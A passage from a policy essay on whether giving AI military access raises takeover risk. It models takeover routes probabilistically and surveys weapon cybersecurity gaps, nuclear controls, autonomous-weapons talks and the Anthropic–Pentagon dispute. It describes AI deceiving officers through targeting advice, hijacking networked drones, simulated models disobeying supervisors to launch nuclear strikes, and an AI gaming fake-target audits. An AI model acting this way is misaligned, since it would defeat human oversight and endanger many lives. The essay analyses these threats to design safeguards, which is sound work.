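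The second route requires time and factories, and a reader of *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI would be most vulnerable to attack while it was still building. For the third route, the AI needs a threat that people believe or leaders whom troops will obey. Either way, it would need cooperation from people who could refuse. A reader of *Stuxnet, Not Skynet* similarly argues that no takeover story can reach its last step if people keep real control of dangerous equipment.

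Steckler also objects to the stories because policymakers and officers are likely to dismiss talk of a dramatic takeover, and may then ignore the people who warn about it. He would rather campaign about badly controlled AI in military use today, since many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of a takeover. This advice about persuasion could be good even if he has underestimated that risk.

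### Dependence without robots

Steckler's examples of slow change are nearly all about equipment, but software changes faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that armed forces can update an autonomous targeting system and spread it across many units before doctrine or formal rules adapt, because they designed their rules for hardware that changes little during its service life. A government would still need the drones first, but it could then make them more autonomous without building new ones.

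An AI could also influence how people use old equipment. It cannot fly an Apache helicopter, but it might choose the crew's target or write the intelligence report that sends them out. Whether this amounts to control depends on how often people reject the AI's advice. Automation bias makes them less likely to reject it, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that people may come to give a system's conclusions as much weight as their own analysis, or more. According to Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that overreliance on AI was a major factor in the Minab school strike, along with outdated intelligence.

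Influence over military advice is much more useful to an AI for starting a war, or for gradually winning more access, than for openly commanding an army against its own government. Officers may accept a bad target because it looks like all the others, but an order to bomb Washington would stand out. To have it carried out, the AI would have to deceive many people with different sources of information, and the deception might last only until the first crews reported what they had seen.

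Some officers and governments may hand over more than Steckler expects because they fear losing. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of a war, and that countries that insist on keeping people in the loop will lose. The prediction depends on AI reaching human-level general ability, and the essay offers it as an untested starting point for planning. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon has also pressed Anthropic to drop the limits that kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused.

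Rendall and colleagues think that a race between the United States and China would increase this pressure. Each country would have less time to make decisions in a crisis and more reason to automate them, and a weaker state that was losing ground might even automate nuclear decisions. Besides defeat and war, they list loss of control over AI as a third danger of such a race. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the pressure could be weaker than American officials assume.

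Both sides could be right about different periods. Steckler's evidence makes a sudden handover of the US military to AI in the next few years look very unlikely. Cotra describes a world after AI has transformed research and industry, when the Pentagon's habits in 2019 may be a poor guide. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the armed forces would change before people learn to recognise and control the risk.

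### How secure are the weapons?

An AI might take weapons that nobody meant to give it. Steckler is confident that it could not, but this assumes that military equipment stays disconnected, and armed forces have been connecting more of it for decades. In 2018, GAO reported "mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in American weapons, as quoted in ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities*. GAO called automation and connectivity fundamental to modern military power but said they make weapons easier to attack.

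Officials were partly responsible for the failures. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that until about 2015 some Pentagon officials avoided security assessments because they did not believe that cybersecurity applied to weapons. Others dismissed the tests as unrealistic, saying the simulated attackers knew too much about the systems. The National Security Agency rejected that excuse. Officials also left known problems unfixed. In one case, they had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

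That report is now eight years old, and the Pentagon may have fixed much of what it described. Newer findings concern related problems. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed 24 of the Pentagon's business computing programmes, which handle administration rather than weapons. Two had no strategy for reducing cyber threats, and four had no plan for meeting a stricter security standard due in 2027.

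An AI could also gain access through the contractors that design and maintain military equipment. *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a second-hand account of an April 2026 report, describes the agency that oversees more than 12,500 sites where companies do classified work. In fiscal year 2025, the agency carried out over 4,600 security reviews and found more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. The account doesn't give their severity.

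This weakens the assumption that officials will have secured a weapon because it would be foolish not to, although it doesn't show that an AI could take over a tank or a missile today. The weapons most worth stealing, such as a fleet of drones that takes all its orders by radio, would also be the easiest to steal in one respect, because they have no crew to object. A thief who broke into the network of a crewed warship would still have to deal with the crew. Steckler's argument is strongest for the forces that exist now, and it gets a little weaker with each system that replaces people with a network connection.

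### Adding up the routes

Steckler's "compounding unlikelihood" is an argument about probability, so an invented example can show how it works and how military access would affect it. Suppose each of his three routes has four steps. The AI has to decide to attempt a takeover, avoid detection until it is ready, get control of enough force or of the people who command it, and then defeat or deter everyone who resists. If each step has an independent 50 per cent chance, a single route succeeds with probability

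0.5^4 = 6.25%.

If the three routes are also independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)^3 = 17.6%.

Now suppose people give the AI control of weapons, so that it no longer has to complete the third step on the first route. That route's chance doubles to 12.5 per cent, and the total rises to

1 − (0.875 × 0.9375^2) = 23.1%.

So access doubles the chance of one route but raises the total by less than a third, because the other two routes haven't changed.

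The three routes are not independent. An AI would probably fail on all of them if people detected it early, and it will not try any of them if it does not want power. The table shows what happens when the routes share some steps, so that each shared step either succeeds for all three or fails for all three.

| Steps that all three routes share | Chance of success without access | Chance if access supplies an unshared step on one route |
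|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| One | 16.5% | 21.3% |
| Two | 14.5% | 18.0% |
| Three | 10.9% | 12.5% |

This kind of correlation lowers the total because extra routes help less when the same setback would block them all. If every step were shared, three routes would be no better than one, and the total would be 6.25 per cent.

But military access might supply a step that every route to takeover needs. Suppose the routes share two steps, deciding to attempt a takeover and avoiding detection. If military secrecy made it certain that nobody outside would notice, the total probability of takeover would double from 14.5 to 28.9 per cent, a much larger increase than from being given weapons. With both secrecy and weapons, it would be 35.9 per cent. Better odds of success could also make every route more likely by persuading an AI to attempt a takeover in the first place.

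Steps can also be correlated with each other, and this works against Steckler. Suppose we do not know whether a future AI will be extremely capable or fairly limited, and think each is equally likely. The capable one would succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time and the limited one 10 per cent. The average chance for each step is still 50 per cent, but a single route now succeeds with probability

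½ × (0.9^4 + 0.1^4) = 32.8%,

which is over five times the original figure. With three routes the total is 48 per cent. Multiplying many doubtful steps gives a small number only if success at one step tells us little about the others, and an AI that is good enough to hide from its developers is probably better than average at the rest.

Steckler could fairly answer that 50 per cent is far too generous. If the steps were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance, one route would have a 0.16 per cent chance of success and the three routes together about 0.5 per cent. Giving the AI weapons would then raise the total to about 1.1 per cent, which is still small but more than double. The harder the steps are, the greater the proportional increase in an AI's chances when people complete one for it.

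## Which limits on military access would lower the risk?

A limit on military access is worth having if it closes a route to harm, such as an accidental missile launch or an AI turning a drone fleet against its owners, and if someone can check that the people it binds are following it. Most limits that governments and companies have tried so far meet one of these conditions better than the other.

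### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not define human control or agree to inspections. A month later, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act for 2025, as a statement of policy with no penalty for ignoring it. Under this policy, AI should not weaken the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

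Both commitments cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces. It relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its five priorities is to add nuclear command, control and communications to the same system. A false alarm could therefore reach the president without anyone breaking either commitment.

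Neither country can inspect the other's launch system, but this matters less than it would for most weapons, because a government gains little from missiles that can fire without its permission. The exception is a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders before they can give an order. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

A physical step that only a person can take is easier to check than a promise. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must simultaneously turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both. An AI that controlled every screen in the room could deceive the officers but could not turn the switches itself. An inspector can trace the wiring to check that software has no other way to send the signal, without having to work out the AI's goals.

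Instructions to a model are a poor substitute for a switch, which works the same way whichever model is running. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some AI models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and carried out nuclear strikes. The 12 models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

Requiring a person to carry out a physical step before a weapon can be used suits weapons that people hope never to use. It is harder to apply to drones, because arming a drone by hand gives a person no control over it once it is in the air. Armies could still leave refuelling and reloading to people, so that a fleet that turned against its owners would run out of fuel or ammunition within hours or days. Automating the supply depots would remove this protection.

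### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The rule exempts some systems, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

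Careful review and testing should reduce accidents, but they do less to prevent a takeover, because an AI controlling a fleet could behave well through every review and then use the fleet against its owners once it was in service. Outsiders also see little of the reviews, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress.

British policy has been similarly easy to change. In 2022 the government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. By June 2026, Semafor reported, officials were considering dropping the rule that people must always choose targets.

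A treaty would be harder to abandon, but countries have been discussing one for more than ten years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

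The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

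The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Such a ban could do a lot to prevent massacres. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

The ban on autonomous weapons would do much less to limit the most capable AI. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The rules could cover a simple drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank, but they would not cover a general-purpose model that ranks thousands of targets for officers to approve. Even if a treaty worked as intended, an AI adviser could still have great influence over a war.

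Checking compliance would be difficult too. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with verifying the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned certain nuclear missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only one of them, the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no equivalent measurement that would reveal an AI's dangerous behaviour in advance. Two drones might differ only in their software, and an army could install the banned version the day after an inspection.

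Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal arms control may have to wait. In the meantime, rivals could use confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They might tell each other how they test autonomous weapons, for example. A government could still lie, but honest governments would have less reason to assume the worst.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

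A company that supplies AI can also set limits on its use. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The correspondence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

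Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

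Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, declared it a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

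Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called it in real time. Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

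The Pentagon and the company held similar positions on the weapons themselves. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, WFMD reported. The two sides mainly disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that an army could not practically ask a supplier for permission during an attack. But it could have defended that principle without banning contractors from unrelated business with the company.

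Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Lin (2026), the federal judge hearing the case in California, temporarily restored the earlier position but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In August, she issued a final ruling for Anthropic. A month later, the appeals court in Washington ruled against the company under the other law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the difference.

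| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision from 2010 against sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon have good grounds? | No, it had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Yes, it could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation |
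| Result | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Discussing what appears to be the same incident, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. The California judge found only that an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

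The appeals court ruled two to one. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required a hostile motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that they did not matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

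Anthropic's limit would have kept a highly capable model from directing lethal force, which is an important route to harm, but it was only a term in a contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its policy by technical means, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. Those findings badly weakened the Pentagon's case that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but they also mean that the company would probably have learned of a breach by the Pentagon only through a leak.

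Developers can build a limit into the model itself by training it to refuse certain tasks. This kind of limit is easier to test, because anyone with access can give the model forbidden tasks and see whether it refuses. But it also troubled the appeals court, whose majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to exclude a supplier because its model refuses tasks as it was trained to.

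### AI that obeys the law

Ajeya Cotra would have Congress or another authority set the limit instead of leaving it to a company. On Planned Obsolescence, she proposes requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The companies would also need internal controls to stop the chief executive, or anyone else, from secretly training a model to do otherwise.

A law-following model in an army would carry out an order to shoot down an enemy missile but refuse one to arrest members of parliament. It could replace some of the protection a country loses when machines take over from soldiers who might have refused unlawful orders. It would also answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, because lawmakers would set the limit. The Pentagon says it wants Claude only for lawful purposes, so in principle such a model would do everything the department has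 asked for.

They would probably disagree about who decides what is lawful. Military law often depends on judgment, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A model may lack the information to judge this, and officers might give it false facts or a secret legal opinion. It could also refuse a lawful order in an emergency, which the Pentagon said it feared. As a compromise, the model could refuse only plainly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a military lawyer. But a model that follows the law will still help a would-be dictator who changes the law first.

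This proposal is mainly a defence against people who misuse AI. It would do less against a misaligned AI, because the training meant to make that AI obey the law might also have failed. Testers could give the model thousands of illegal orders and still miss a secret instruction to obey one person on one day. Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance. That party would need to see how the company trained the model as well as how the model answers questions.

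### Selling the best models to everyone

Cotra also proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Without such a rule, she worries, a company with a huge lead could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. If the model were for sale, the government and rival companies could use it to defend themselves.

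An auditor would have to know which models the company was running on its own computers, which is manageable if the auditor can inspect the data centres. The larger problem is that selling to anyone includes selling to criminals and hostile governments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. A rule requiring immediate sale to all buyers would have prevented this kind of caution. A workable version might require sale only to governments and vetted companies at first, although the seller could then use the vetting to keep rivals out.

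Keeping several companies at the same level would also stop one from getting too far ahead. Cotra sees a conflict between this and reducing the risk of AI takeover, because in a close race each company has less time to make sure that its models do what people intend and to build controls in case they don't. A company far ahead could slow down without losing its lead, but it might also gain power that nobody could check. She adds that keeping the companies level would be hard even if everyone wanted to. Her own proposal may have some of the same problem, because rivals could buy the leader's model, study it and catch up.

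### Several suppliers

Armed forces can reduce their dependence on one company without trying to control the whole industry. Suppose that one model runs an entire drone fleet and has a 2 per cent chance of turning on its owners. If three companies' models each run a third of the fleet, and each has the same 2 per cent risk independently, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls to

0.02^3 = 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000.

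The chance that at least one third of the fleet turns hostile rises to about 6 per cent. That increase is worth accepting if the other two thirds can defeat the hostile third, but not if a third of the drones could start a nuclear war.

Most of the benefit also depends on the models failing for different reasons. If half of each model's risk came from a cause all three shared, such as similar training, the chance of losing the whole fleet would still be about 1 per cent. An auditor would find it hard to measure how independent the models are, even though counting the suppliers is easy.

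An army could also use a second company's model to check the first. One model might propose a strike, the other would look for reasons to reject it, and an officer would see both the proposal and the objections. This would not increase the number of armed systems, because the second model would need no access to weapons.

Having more suppliers can weaken the limits that suppliers set. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic partly because he had others to choose from. A government that wants both several suppliers and firm limits would do better to write the same limits into every contract, so that companies cannot win business by removing them.

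### Fewer permissions, more reports

Stix and colleagues, in their guide to preparing for loss of control, agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that a system should have only the permissions its task requires. They treat the armed forces as a high-stakes setting and advise planners to consider every action that a new connection would make possible. For example, a model that forecasts fuel shortages may need to read supply records but does not need to send orders. Such limits prevent a model that gives advice from also issuing commands, and a technician can check them by trying to send an order from the model's account.

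An advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. An officer who works with a helpful system every day may also come to see its limits as a nuisance. It would be safer if only someone who does not use the system could widen its access, and had to justify the change in writing.

Even careful limits will sometimes fail, and other people can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires leading AI developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The law would do little for classified military work, because a developer that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model cannot report what goes wrong there.

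Armed forces would therefore have to report such incidents themselves. A small body with security clearance could receive the full account and tell developers which model had failed and how, leaving out the mission and location. There is a Cold War precedent for sharing sensitive warnings. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. They did so because each feared what the other might do if it misunderstood an explosion.

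Reporting could prevent the same model's next attempt, but it would not stop an attack already under way. Nobody can prove that an office has reported everything, though automatic logs sent straight to the cleared body and legal protection for staff who report would make concealment harder.

### What if rivals don't reciprocate?

The usual objection to these limits, that an enemy may ignore them, is serious for some of them but hardly matters for others. A country that requires a human to operate its nuclear launch switches, spreads its contracts among suppliers and investigates its own accidents becomes safer even if no other country does the same. It also loses little by making its AI refuse to take part in a coup, since that refusal wouldn't help a foreign enemy.

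The objection is much stronger against a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. If jamming cuts drones off from their operators, the side that obeys the ban may lose to a side whose drones keep attacking. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to try a new process outside the UN framework, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

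Narrow rules are more likely to survive this pressure than a general ban. The Red Cross proposal would allow a gun that shoots down incoming drones, with certain restrictions. An army also loses less than it might expect from a ban on unpredictable weapons, because officers have little use for a weapon that may attack their own troops.

### When approval becomes a formality

A rule that a person must approve every strike can fail even if everyone obeys it. If automation bias leads officers to accept whatever the software suggests, the records will still show that a human approved each target.

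Armed forces can measure how often officers catch wrong targets. Airport security software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. Auditors could similarly add 50 targets known to be wrong to a day's list of 5,000, with a safeguard to remove them before any attack. If officers rejected only five of the 50, the review would be catching 10 per cent of this kind of error, and the armed forces would need more reviewers or fewer targets.

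Testing whether officers catch fake targets would turn a vague promise of human judgment into something a parliament could check every year. But officers might catch clumsy fakes and still miss a plausible mistake, and an AI that was deliberately deceiving them might recognise the fakes and flag them to look trustworthy. Officers would also need a source of information that the same AI had not prepared.

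### A capable system without weapons

None of these military rules would stop the unarmed system that Karnofsky and Cotra describe. A government that kept AI completely out of its armed forces might feel too safe and pay less attention to what happens inside AI companies.

The best reply is that such an AI would probably still need some way to use or resist force later, and these limits would make that harder to get. Hacked servers are less useful against an army that needs people to operate its nuclear switches by hand and reload its drones. Some of these measures would also work inside an AI company, where minimal permissions and outside auditors could make a hidden operation harder to start.

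But an AI might find ways to cause harm without using the armed forces. Rules about missiles or drones don't cover the chemical plants in RAND's climate scenario, for example. The companies that run those plants and the plants' inspectors would have to protect them.
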